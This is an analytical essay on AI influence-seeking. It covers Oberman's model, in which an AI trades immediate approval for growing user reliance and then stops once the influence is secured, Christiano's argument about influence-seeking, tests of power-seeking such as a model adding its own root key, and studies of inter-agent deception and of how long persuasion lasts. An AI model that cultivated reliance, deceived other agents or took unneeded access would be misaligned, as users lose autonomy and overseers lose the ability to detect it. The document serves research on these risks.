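# Accumulation, durability and dependence as criteria for AI influence-seeking

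## What separates lasting influence from influence on a single occasion?

In the study of AI systems, influence means a change in what a person, group or other agent believes, wants or does that would not have occurred without the system. A chatbot can cause such a change in one conversation and never affect that person again. It can also gain a lasting ability to affect them, because they come to rely on it, come to want different things, or give it a role that they cannot easily take back. Some AI safety researchers study whether some systems tend to build up that ability, and how anyone could tell. Three possible signs are accumulation, which means the influence grows with use, durability, which means it lasts, and dependence, which means it is hard to withdraw.

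Suppose one shopping assistant persuades 30 of every 100 users to buy something they would otherwise not have bought, but none of the 100 ever returns. A second assistant changes the choice of only 10 in 100, but a year later its users consult it before every purchase. In the first conversation, the first assistant changes three times as many choices as the second. But its influence ends there, at an average of 0.3 purchases per user, while someone who consults the second assistant about fifty purchases a year will make about five of them differently. These numbers are only illustrative.

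Economists distinguish a stock, which is an amount held at a given moment, such as the water in a bath, from a flow, which is an amount that moves over a period, such as the litres per minute from the tap. For influence, the flow is the change a system brings about during a session or a week, and the stock is the hold it has at a given moment on what people will do next. The adviser's stock of influence grew over the year even though the adviser never became more persuasive on any single question.

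Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that the safety of an AI system that can only talk has to hold over a relationship. This replies to an old idea in AI safety that such a system is safe because people are free to ignore it, a freedom Oberman calls "a property of a single exchange". Oberman's formal model therefore treats the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice as a stock that the system's own messages can raise.

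Persuasion experiments usually measure influence on a single occasion. Researchers record people's views, let some of them talk to a system, then record the views again and compare the shift with that of a control group. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations gathered in several waves, responds to the habit of treating attitude change as a single end-point. Measuring only once can hide how much an effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI was 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation and 1.9 at follow-up. Looking at a single session can also miss influence that builds up over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a taxonomy of effects that surface only over extended use, includes persuasion spread so thinly across sessions that it can't be detected from one session alone.

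A score from one session is some evidence of accumulated influence, because influence builds up through individual sessions. But once an adviser has a lot of influence, it can shape a user's choices without persuasion. If a user buys whatever the adviser names first, the adviser makes no arguments, and a search of the transcript for persuasive language finds none.

### Criteria that can come apart

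Influence accumulates when earlier influence makes later influence larger or easier to exert. It is durable when it remains after contact with the system ends. Reliance means acting on what the system says instead of on one's own judgement. It becomes dependence when it is hard to end because the person would lose skills, alternatives or comfort.

A comedian's first laughs make later ones easier to get, so the comedian's influence accumulates during a show, but it fades soon afterwards and the audience doesn't come to depend on the comedian. A stranger on a train who mentions that a certain mushroom is poisonous may change what a fellow passenger eats for forty years. That influence is durable, but it doesn't make the passenger easier for the stranger to influence again, and the passenger doesn't need a second conversation.

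It is harder to construct an example of dependence without accumulation or durability. Suppose a traveller lets her tour group leave without her and continues with a hired interpreter in a country whose language she can't read or speak. She has to take his word for nearly everything, and dismissing him would strand her. But his influence over her doesn't grow during the trip, and it ends when she flies home.

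Ordinary cases mix accumulation, durability and dependence. Oberman's example is a driver using a directions app. The app is usually right, so the driver stops checking it, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The app's influence has grown with use and become hard to give up. Whether it is durable depends on what one counts as influence. If the phone dies, the app no longer picks the turns, but the driver still can't find the way without it.

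Users' growing warmth towards a system is weaker evidence of lasting influence than it seems. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over successive sessions, participants in every condition came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful. This could be an early sign of accumulating influence, but thinking better of a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that it affects people's choices more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an earlier study in which attachment rose over five weeks of social and emotional use but dependence did not.

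"Dependence" is also used more loosely. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), on software engineers, applies the word to functional, repeated use that may reduce independent thinking over time, and reserves "addiction" for compulsive use that continues despite harm. By that definition, a programmer who opens a language model every morning may count as dependent even if she could stop tomorrow without losing anything. The narrower meaning, which requires that stopping would cause some loss, is a better criterion because someone can test it by taking the system away and observing what happens.

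Without such a check, researchers have to infer dependence from observable signs. With decision aids, the usual sign of overreliance is that the user accepted a wrong output. Emotional conversations seldom produce an output that can be identified as wrong, so *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks instead for reliance on AI companions that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined real use of language models, describes users who dismissed other sources of support and showed acute distress at the prospect of losing access, which is an outward sign that stopping would be hard for them.

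### Where a stock of influence sits

Reliance makes influence last by making it part of a person's habits. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, a distinction *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* takes from the automation researchers Lee and See. An accountant may distrust a piece of software and still run every figure through it because the office has nothing else.

Influence can also last by changing what people want. If a video service leaves a viewer with a lasting taste for outrage, the viewer will look for it elsewhere after cancelling the subscription. Researchers call this a preference shift, and have studied it in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Oberman, whose model covers only reliance, distinguishes it from a preference shift. Reliance reduces a person's power to achieve their goals without changing the goals, while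 a preference shift changes the goals and leaves that power intact.

Finally, influence can last outside the person, in an entrenched position, meaning one that others can no longer easily remove, replace or overrule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, but still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The test is whether the organisation can reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of any formal right to withdraw it.

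These differences affect how the criteria would work as a test. Removing a system for a month would quickly reveal reliance, because its users would find things they could no longer do. If the system had instead shifted their preferences, removing it would produce no visible change, since they would go on wanting what they had come to want. And if its position were entrenched enough, nobody would be able to remove it to run the test.

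The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, sorts influence by its means instead. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's experiments, Gausen (2025) defines human influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. She divides the capability into deception (deliberately and strategically misinforming a user), persuasion (directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions) and relationship-seeking (encouraging users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions). The institute's earlier *Our Research Agenda* listed imperceptible influence under a separate heading, and named the risk that extended interaction with personalised systems could manipulate people's preferences.

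None of these categories specifies how long an effect lasts. Gausen argues separately that influence "accumulates with time", can increase over repeated exposure, and varies with the user and the setting. Tests that score only a model's replies therefore miss much of it, so her team prefers randomised trials with human participants. She also notes that a system can use the rapport it has built, or what it has learned about a user, to persuade more effectively, so what it accumulates could increase its influence on later occasions.

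Her evidence of change over time came from a month-long trial with 3,500 people, in which participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. This is good evidence that the pull of AI companionship grew, but it does not show that the system could change those people's beliefs or purchases more easily at the end of the month than at the start, which accumulation in the strict sense requires.

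### Having influence and seeking it

Influence-seeking is a disposition to gain or keep influence beyond what the assigned task needs. A system can have a great deal of influence without this disposition. Weather forecasts, for example, change what millions of people wear, but nobody thinks the forecasting model is seeking anything. A system can also have the disposition and almost no influence, like a chatbot that begs users to stay but doesn't stop them from leaving.

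Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* established the term in AI safety. Its second part describes patterns that seek and expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Christiano argues that machine learning searches through a very large number of candidate ways of behaving and keeps those that score well on a training objective. Once the candidates understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. A good score is therefore not enough to distinguish it from a system that pursues the intended goal.

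Christiano did not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking system. A wide variety of goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests it would happen often. But training modifies systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be useful. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

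Early on, in this account, influence-seeking systems gain ground by being useful and looking harmless, for instance by making reasonable recommendations "in order to be more widely consulted for advice". That is the shopping adviser again. From outside, it looks just like an adviser whom people consult because the advice is good. (Christiano meant "influence" more widely than talk: in the comments under the essay he gave control of the military as a central example.)

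Measuring an AI system's ability to influence others does not show whether that influence lasts. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed one AI agent to win another's approval for a proposal that the other had grounds to reject. Across three such settings, the instruction to deceive raised approval by about 31 percentage points, the instruction to persuade by 19 and the instruction to coerce by 6. Part of the increase may come from the study's design, because the instructed agents could keep trying after a refusal, while the baseline runs stopped at the first decision. The agents also tried to win approval because the researchers told them to. These settings lasted at most eight turns, and the longest of the study's other settings lasted at most sixteen, so the results provide no evidence on whether an agent that has yielded once yields more easily next time.

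Detecting influence-seeking requires a baseline for what a task needs. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) built one for a related disposition, power-seeking. They had seven language models work as administrators of a Linux computer, defined the minimum permissions and resources each task needed, and checked whether the models took more. One warning sign would be a model adding its own key to the root account while setting up a login service. After correction for judging errors, the estimated rates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5 per cent across the models.

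What counts as seeking influence depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulates a community of language-model agents, uses short-term survival as the baseline, so an agent that attacks another to avoid starving counts as preserving itself, and one that attacks when already well supplied counts as seeking power. Permissions and food can at least be counted, but it is much less clear how much a person needs to rely on an AI to get good driving directions.

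### Policy, reward and horizon

A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed to a program that had learned to collect power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. The commenter argued that if pleasing the developers is a good way to gain influence, the program should have finished the race to keep them content, so that it could go on collecting power-ups for longer. The commenter doubted that giving the program a model of its supervisors would have changed its behavior. How far ahead its rewards lay might have made a difference.

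The score at each step is the reward. A policy is the rule that fixes what the program does in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. The horizon is how far ahead the rewards lie that the system counts. In formulas the discount factor sets it, a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward k rounds ahead counts for γᵏ of its face value, so the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

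and the effective horizon is of the order of 1/(1 − γ) rounds: about 2 when γ is 0.5, about 10 when γ is 0.9.

Suppose an assistant earns points for its users' approval and can answer a question in two ways. A complete answer earns 10 points now and settles the matter. A partial answer earns 6 now and brings the user back two rounds later, for another 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the partial answer is worth 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 8, less than the complete answer. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 6 + 0.81 × 8 = 12.48. The partial answer becomes better once γ exceeds about 0.71, even though the user and the assistant's abilities stay the same. Cultivation means giving up some immediate usefulness or approval to raise later reliance, and whether it earns more points overall depends heavily on the horizon.

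If the program controlling the boat could earn no rewards after the race, it had nothing to gain from its developers' goodwill, which explains its behaviour.

However, a long horizon in training does not determine what the trained system is disposed to do. Christiano worried that quite different policies can earn the same reward. For example, one policy might give partial answers because it tracks whether the user will return, while another might give them only because it has learned that they score well. The two would behave alike until someone changed what brings users back.

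## When does building up influence pay for the system?

In the partial-answer example, the user came back because a question was still open. In Oberman's model, the system can instead gain from the user's growing reliance. The system's reward in each round is the user's approval, and the model shows when increasing reliance earns the system more reward than giving the most helpful answer every time.

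Oberman proves theorems about a perfectly calculating system and a very simple user, and illustrates them with invented numbers. Oberman did not measure any deployed system.

### How reliance grows and fades

Reliance in the model is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. At 0.3, the person does what the system recommends in three rounds out of ten on average, and in the other seven does what they would have done anyway. From one round to the next it changes by a simple rule:

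next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

The first term is the reliance that carries over from the previous round. If decay is 0.05, the user loses a twentieth of their existing reliance each round, perhaps because they are gradually going back to checking the answers. The second term is what the latest message adds. Flattering or engaging messages have a high cultivation value, and a plain answer has a value of zero. The rule multiplies cultivation by the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so a message with a cultivation value of 0.1 adds ten percentage points to a newcomer's reliance but only one point if the user is already at 90 per cent.

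If the system cultivates in every round, the gains shrink and the losses grow until they balance. At that point decay × reliance equals cultivation × (1 − reliance), and solving for reliance gives

long-run reliance = cultivation / (cultivation + decay)

When cultivation and decay are equal, the user ends up following half of the advice. When cultivation is nine times as large as decay, the user ends up following 90 per cent, and with no decay the share approaches 100 per cent. This can happen slowly. If cultivation and decay are both 0.01, the gap between the current share and its long-run level halves about every 34 rounds.

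Influence accumulates here in one sense, because the same recommendation changes more of what a user does as they rely more on the system. But reliance gets harder to raise as it grows. The decay rate determines durability because it sets how fast reliance fades once the system stops cultivating it.

### The price of a cultivating message

In each round the system chooses between answering and cultivating reliance. Answering gets the most approval in that round but adds no reliance. A cultivating message is slightly less useful, so it gets less approval now, but it raises approval in every later round. This is because Oberman assumes that a user who already defers to the system questions the same answer less and rates it higher.

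In the worked example, a full unit of reliance would add 1 point of approval per round, and reliance does not decay. A newcomer gives the best answer 1 point. A cultivating message with a cultivation value of 0.01 gets 0.9 points, 0.1 less than the best answer, but raises the newcomer's reliance from 0 to 0.01. This adds 0.01 points to every later round, so without discounting, the system would make up the lost 0.1 points in ten rounds.

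With a discount factor of γ, all the later rounds together count for γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ) rounds at full value. At γ = 0.95 that is 19 rounds, so the message returns 0.19 points for a cost of 0.1. At γ = 0.9 it is only 9 rounds, and the message returns 0.09, which is a loss. The break-even point is where γ/(1 − γ) equals 10, at γ ≈ 0.909. Writing c for the cost, α for the approval gained per unit of reliance, η for cultivation and δ for decay, the general formula for this patience threshold is

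γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

A system whose discount factor is at or below γ* does best by giving its best answer in every round. Above γ*, it should start by cultivating reliance, but if reliance does not decay, it should eventually stop. A cultivating message sent to a user whose reliance is already ε returns only 0.19 × (1 − ε), because less of the user's behaviour remains to be influenced. That return falls to 0.1, the cost of the message, when ε is about 0.47. Starting from zero reliance, the system reaches this level after 64 cultivating messages and then gives its best answer in every round. It sends the cultivating messages first because reliance gained early earns approval for longer.

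Oberman points out that stopping is not very reassuring, since by then the system already has the influence. With no decay, the system also keeps that influence. Someone who examined only the messages after round 64 would find only the most helpful answers, given to a user who follows nearly half of them without question. A more patient system would stop later. At γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives a stopping level of about 90 per cent.

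Over the whole relationship, the system that cultivates 64 times earns only about 1.2 points more than the 20 it would have earned by always answering, a gain of 6 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on how well cultivation works. If a cultivating message adds 0.1 instead of 0.01, and still reduces the system's payoff by 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.909 to 0.5. A system with γ = 0.45 then never cultivates, while one with γ = 0.55 cultivates exactly twice, which raises reliance to 19 per cent.

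Decay lowers the return on building influence, because the reliance that a message creates wears off. If reliance decays at rate δ per round, the return on the first message becomes αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). In the original example at γ = 0.95, a decay of 1 per cent a round cuts the return from 0.19 to 0.16, and a decay of 5 per cent cuts it to 0.097, just under the cost. At 5 per cent, the patience threshold rises to about 0.952, which is above γ, so the system should always answer.

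If cultivation is still worthwhile when reliance decays, the system may never stop cultivating. Oberman computed a case with a cultivation value of 0.1, a decay of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy there is to cultivate in every round, and reliance settles at two thirds. Without decay, the same system would cultivate for 21 rounds and stop with reliance at 89 per cent. So decay leaves the user less reliant but makes the cultivation permanent, which might make it easier to detect. Oberman found this pattern by computing four sets of parameters and has no general proof of where cultivation stops when reliance decays.

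### What a cap or a memory reset would limit

The older safety proposals that Oberman criticises, known as boxing, restrict what a system can do and then rely on the restriction. For a system that only talks, a developer might check at launch that no single message can do much. If users follow 1 per cent of the advice, each message has at most a 1 per cent chance of changing what a user does. That limit is correct on the first day, but in the worked example it has risen to 47 per cent by the time the system stops cultivating, even though every message stayed within the limit that applied when the system sent it.

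To compare stronger safeguards, Oberman needs a measure of what the user loses. The measure is how much the user could still be sure of achieving, whatever the system said. In the worked example, the user values a hard task, always chooses it when alone, and receives advice to do an easy one instead. At a reliance of 0.47, they can be sure of doing the hard task in only 53 per cent of rounds. This counts as a loss of power even if the system is kind. A system that always recommended the user's own choice would do no harm, but the user would have no protection if it changed its advice. (Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a related measure of human power as a goal for AI systems to pursue.)

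The total loss is the reduced guarantee from now on plus the worse position that past advice has already led the user into. Oberman then subtracts whatever good the system does.

A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level regardless of what happens in the conversation. This limits the first part of the loss. With a cap of 0.2 in the worked example, the user can be sure of the hard task in at least 80 per cent of rounds. The bound that holds for every situation is much weaker. It equals the cap divided by (1 − γ)², which at γ = 0.95 is 400 times the cap, while the largest possible loss is 20. A cap of 5 per cent or more therefore gives no general guarantee, though it may work well in a particular case. A cap also does not remove the reason to cultivate if it leaves room for one cultivating message. Someone must also enforce the cap, and Oberman notes that the people in an institution that sets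 one are users of these systems themselves.

A memory reset returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If the reset comes early enough, a cultivating message can't recover the points lost by sending it, so the system has no incentive to cultivate. In a 15-round session, the first message loses 0.1 points and gains 0.097 over the 14 later rounds. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102. The best policy therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

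However, the difference in behaviour is tiny in a 16-round session. The system does best by cultivating only in its opening message, reliance ends at 1 per cent, and the system gains 0.002 points on a total of about 11. Training on noisy ratings from real people would probably not pick up so small an advantage. In 30-round sessions, the system does best with twelve cultivating messages, and reliance reaches about 11 per cent. The incentive grows with the length of the session, which matters more than the exact figure of 15 rounds because a test using only short sessions could miss the incentive.

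A reset also doesn't limit how much influence the system can have within a session. If the system cultivated users for some reason other than approval, it could still bring a newcomer to 13 per cent by the last round of a 15-round session. A user who already trusted it would start much higher.

A more practical difficulty is that deleting a chatbot's memory does not return the user's habit to its starting level, as the reset requires. A driver whose directions app forgets every previous journey will probably still follow it on the next one. Oberman's formula allows for a user who remains partly reliant after each reset, but it treats that level of reliance as fixed. If cultivation in one session raised the level at which the next began, the system could again benefit from it in later sessions.

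Neither a cap on reliance nor a memory reset undoes what has already happened to the user. Suppose a system recommends in every round that a user cash in a pension, which can never be restored. If a cap holds the user's reliance at 5 per cent, the chance that the user still has the pension after t rounds is 0.95ᵗ, which is below one half after 14 rounds and about 5 per cent after 60. A memory reset does not prevent the loss either, because the system regains some influence in each new session and has more chances to persuade the user. If reliance fell to zero after the user cashed in the pension, the user would regain control of every later decision but could not get the pension back.

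### How far the assumptions can be trusted

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence for the assumption that approval rises with reliance. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate to interactions with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions. The study also found that a preference model, a program that stands in for human ratings during training, sometimes gave a higher score to the riskier of two replies, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

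But these findings don't show that a given user rates the same answer more highly after coming to rely on the system. People may simply like being agreed with. In that case, the cultivating message earns more approval straight away, and there is no early loss of approval to make up. Oberman notes that without this loss, the patience threshold is zero and the horizon doesn't matter. A system trained only on immediate ratings would build up reliance without looking ahead. So the finding in *Who's in Charge?* may be evidence against the trade-off in the model, while also making it more likely that systems will build up reliance.

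A less conspicuous assumption is that plain answers build no reliance. This fits badly with Oberman's own example of the driver, who stopped checking the app because it was usually right. The quality of advice is left out so that the guarantees hold however good or bad the advice is, but it makes a large difference to whether cultivation is worthwhile for the system. Suppose plain answers build reliance at 0.005 a round, half as fast as cultivating messages. A cultivating message then adds only the difference, and later answers would have supplied part of that anyway. In the worked example its return falls from 0.19 to about 0.087, so the system should always answer. The user's reliance still reaches 27 per cent after 64 rounds and goes on rising towards 100. Reliance can therefore accumulate even when the system never gives up usefulness to get it, so measuring its growth would not reveal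 whether the system was seeking influence.

The single number for reliance also leaves out how reliance differs between subjects. A reliance of 0.5 could mean that someone follows half of the advice on every subject, or all of the advice about cooking and none of it about money. Oberman accepts that real reliance varies by subject and task, but expects the results to hold for any process in which reliance grows towards a ceiling and fades.

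A single number also can't distinguish a user who follows advice blindly from one who follows it after checking that it is correct. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) separates these cases. Its users can answer alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. Checking takes time and effort, and users can see what their colleagues do. Across the settings it explored, harder tasks increased overreliance, and seeing others accept answers reduced checking. These results also come from a model, and the paper presents them as hypotheses for experiments. If the effects are real, reliance could spread through an office without the system sending any cultivating messages, which cannot happen in Oberman's model.

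Some of the model's omissions make it too pessimistic. It assumes that in each round the user either complies or does what they would have done anyway. Real people also use advice to make plans of their own. For example, a driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a user who can respond in this way is never worse off than the model's user, and may be better off at intermediate levels of reliance. It is still unknown whether such a user's power falls steadily as reliance rises.

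Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that users never lose skills through disuse. If a driver forgets how to navigate, neither a cap nor a reset restores the skill, and this loss can happen even if the system has no incentive to cause it. The model also leaves out preference shifts, which could occur even if reliance stayed at zero.

In the model, the user has a habit of complying, which the system can exploit while it is there. This is not dependence in the strict sense, because the user's skills are fixed. If the system disappeared, the user would immediately go back to making their own choices as capably as before, though perhaps from a worse position.

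### Habits and switching costs

Economists have studied similar investments for decades. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a consumer who builds up a stock of "consumption capital" by consuming an addictive good. In the simplest version, the stock changes by

change in stock = consumption − decay × stock

This closely resembles the rule for reliance, except that the stock has no ceiling and the consumer, not a seller or adviser, decides how fast to add to it. Past consumption can make present consumption more rewarding, and the consumer weighs that reward against the full price of the good, which is its market price plus the money value of any future harm. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. This happens when a larger stock raises the reward from consuming by more than it raises the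 full price.

Heavy discounting makes addiction to harmful goods more likely, because the future harm counts for less in the person's decision. In Oberman's model, patience makes cultivation more likely, because the system is the one planning ahead and cultivation is an investment. These results are compatible, and together they suggest that lasting influence is most likely when a system with a long horizon advises someone who gives little weight to the future. Oberman's model can't represent such a person, because its user doesn't decide how reliant to become.

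Becker and Murphy also allow for tipping points. If past consumption has a strong enough effect, someone who starts just below a certain level gives up the good entirely, while someone just above it consumes more and more. They use this to explain why people tend to smoke either a lot or hardly at all. In Oberman's model, by contrast, constant cultivation eventually brings every user to the same level. If reliance on AI systems also has tipping points, average reliance could rise only slightly while a minority's reliance grows without limit and everyone else loses interest.

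The claim that addicts follow a consistent plan is contentious. The philosopher Jon Elster objects that many addicts are ambivalent and want more self-control, which the theory has trouble explaining. But the arithmetic of a stock that grows with use and decays without it doesn't depend on whether addicts plan consistently.

Competition between firms is a closer parallel to the system's side of the relationship. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) considers products that are identical until someone buys one. After that, a customer who changes supplier has to learn a new product, pay to make the change or forgo a discount for repeat purchases. The firm's stock is its existing customers, and investing in them pays because the firm can charge them more later. Firms therefore compete hard for market share early on. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and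 Klemperer, 1992) extends the analysis to a market that never ends, where new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period, and finds that switching costs raise prices and profits.

A firm that sets a low opening price gives up early profit, just as a system that cultivates gives up approval. But the firm's incentive to invest in market share changes gradually with its patience, whereas a system in Oberman's model has no reason to cultivate until it crosses the threshold. Klemperer's firms also have rivals, unlike Oberman's system, and their customers' switching costs do not grow with each use of the product.

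Switching costs capture the dependence missing from Oberman's model, because a customer who leaves has to give something up. A company that checks every answer its AI system gives could have almost no reliance on it in Oberman's sense, but might still find the system expensive to replace because its staff have learned to use it and all its records are stored there.

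## How long does a change of mind last after talking to an AI?

Oberman's model uses an invented decay rate. For changes of opinion, researchers can measure something similar by asking people the same questions again weeks or months after they talked to an AI. The results differ widely. One experiment found no fading after two months, while another found that most of the effect had gone after ten months.

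### Conspiracy beliefs

The experiment in which the change of mind did not fade is one of the earliest. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

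In the first of the two main experiments, 1,055 people completed the opening questions, and about 760 of them held a qualifying belief. The researchers randomly assigned 60 per cent of this group to the debunking conversation and the rest to a similar conversation about a neutral topic. Debunking lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral conversation did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Participants' ratings ten days and two months after the conversation were not significantly different from those they gave straight after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the two-month change, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was about 2.3 points either way. So the effect could have shrunk by about a seventh, but probably not by half. About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief,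 the average effect would have been 12.7 points.

These figures predate a correction. The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their correction archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, contains data on 748 people from the first experiment, and its abstract still describes a drop in belief of about 20 per cent that remained after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political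 scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, so the data errors are unlikely to explain the drop.

### Political opinions

Political opinions seem to revert much faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, of whom 29,560 took part in the one with a follow-up. Language models argued for a set position on a political issue, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The immediate effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o works out at about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 per cent of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another. These estimates include only people who answered both times, so we don't know whether those who didn't return had kept less of the effect.

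*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a fall in the AI's effect from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a longer period. Participants had discussed a British policy question with an AI or a human persuader, in some cases a champion debater, while a control group had chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 of the original 4,055 participants (69 per cent) responded, at a median of ten months after their conversation. About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or roughly 3 to 26 per cent. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

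The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return for it as people who had talked to a human. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1, and the researchers detected no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave.

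Part of the immediate effect may not have been a change of mind. The arguments were fresh, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers point out that effects lasting for months are hard to explain that way, so the lasting effect of 1.9 points is better evidence of changed opinions than the immediate effect of 12.9 points.

The conspiracy result may have lasted so much better because the AI answered each participant's own reasons for the belief. Someone who has lost those reasons may have nothing to go back to, whereas someone who hears one side of a policy debate will probably hear the other side again within weeks. This is a guess that the experiments did not test.

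Studies with shorter follow-ups add little evidence about durability. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, researchers surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Spoken conversations with the model moved hypothetical party preferences 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person did, and a week later the effect was 0.8 per cent. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed 47 of 53 mostly young participants for 14 to 16 days. According to the paper, this is too short to tell whether the changes would persist, strengthen or fade over months.

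### What a half-life can hide

The half-life of an effect is the time it takes to fall by half. If the effect decays exponentially, which means that it loses the same proportion every day, then

share remaining after t days = (1/2)^(t / half-life)

Suppose 40 per cent of the change remains after 30 days, which is close to the one-month result for political opinions. The half-life is then 30 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.4), or about 23 days.

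But if an effect shrank to 40 per cent of its size each month, only about 1 per cent would remain after five months and about 0.01 per cent after ten. An effect of 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point. The ten-month follow-up found 1.9 points, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.4, is far higher than exponential decay at that rate predicts. If 14 per cent remains after ten months, the half-life is about 106 days, more than four times the half-life implied by the monthly rate.

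Some of the gap may come from the two experiments using different models and different sets of issues. But the figures also fit an effect that falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. If 14 per cent of the effect were permanent and the rest halved every 17 days, 40 per cent would remain after one month and 14 per cent after ten. An effect that kept falling, but more and more slowly, could also fit the figures. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from steady decay by measuring people only straight after the conversation and a month later. They would need to measure the same people at several later points.

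### Adding up repeated conversations

People who use a chatbot regularly may start each conversation with part of the previous effect still in place. Suppose every conversation moves someone's opinion by a points, and a share r of any effect survives until the next one. Straight after the second conversation the total is a + ar, after the third it is a + ar + ar², and as the conversations continue it levels off at

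a / (1 − r)

One hypothetical system moves opinions by 10 points per conversation, but only a fifth of the effect survives to the next (r = 0.2), so its total levels off at 12.5 points. Another moves opinions by only 3 points per conversation, but nine tenths of the effect survives (r = 0.9), so its total levels off at 30. A test of one conversation would rate the first system more than three times as persuasive, but the second overtakes it by the sixth conversation. The gap is even wider just before each new conversation, when the effects are weakest. In the long run, the first system has 2.5 points left at that stage and the second has 27.

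How much of the effect remains depends on how often people talk to the system as well as on how fast the effect fades. With a half-life of 23 days, a 10-point effect levels off at about 17 points if repeated every month and about 52 if repeated every week. If repeated daily, it would level off at more than 300 points. The scale has only 100 points, so the assumption that every conversation adds the same amount must fail well before the total gets that high.

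One reason is saturation, because someone who already mostly agrees has less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. Saturation can change the ranking of the two imaginary systems. Suppose each conversation uses up a fixed share of the user's remaining room to move. If a user starts with 40 points of room, the second system still ends up ahead, but only 18 points to 12. If the user starts with only 12, the first system stays ahead, about 10 points to 9.

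People may also become harder to persuade as they get bored, notice the system's aim or think of counterarguments. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, the second system could never move anyone by more than 6 points in total, even if the effects never faded.

If part of each effect were permanent, the total would instead keep rising until saturation or resistance stopped it. For example, suppose a person has one conversation a month for a year, and each shifts their view by 10 points. If each effect steadily shrinks to 40 per cent of its size every month, the total is just under 17 points after the twelfth conversation. If 14 per cent of each effect is permanent and the rest halves every 17 days, the total is about 29. But after a single conversation, the two patterns would look the same at a one-month follow-up.

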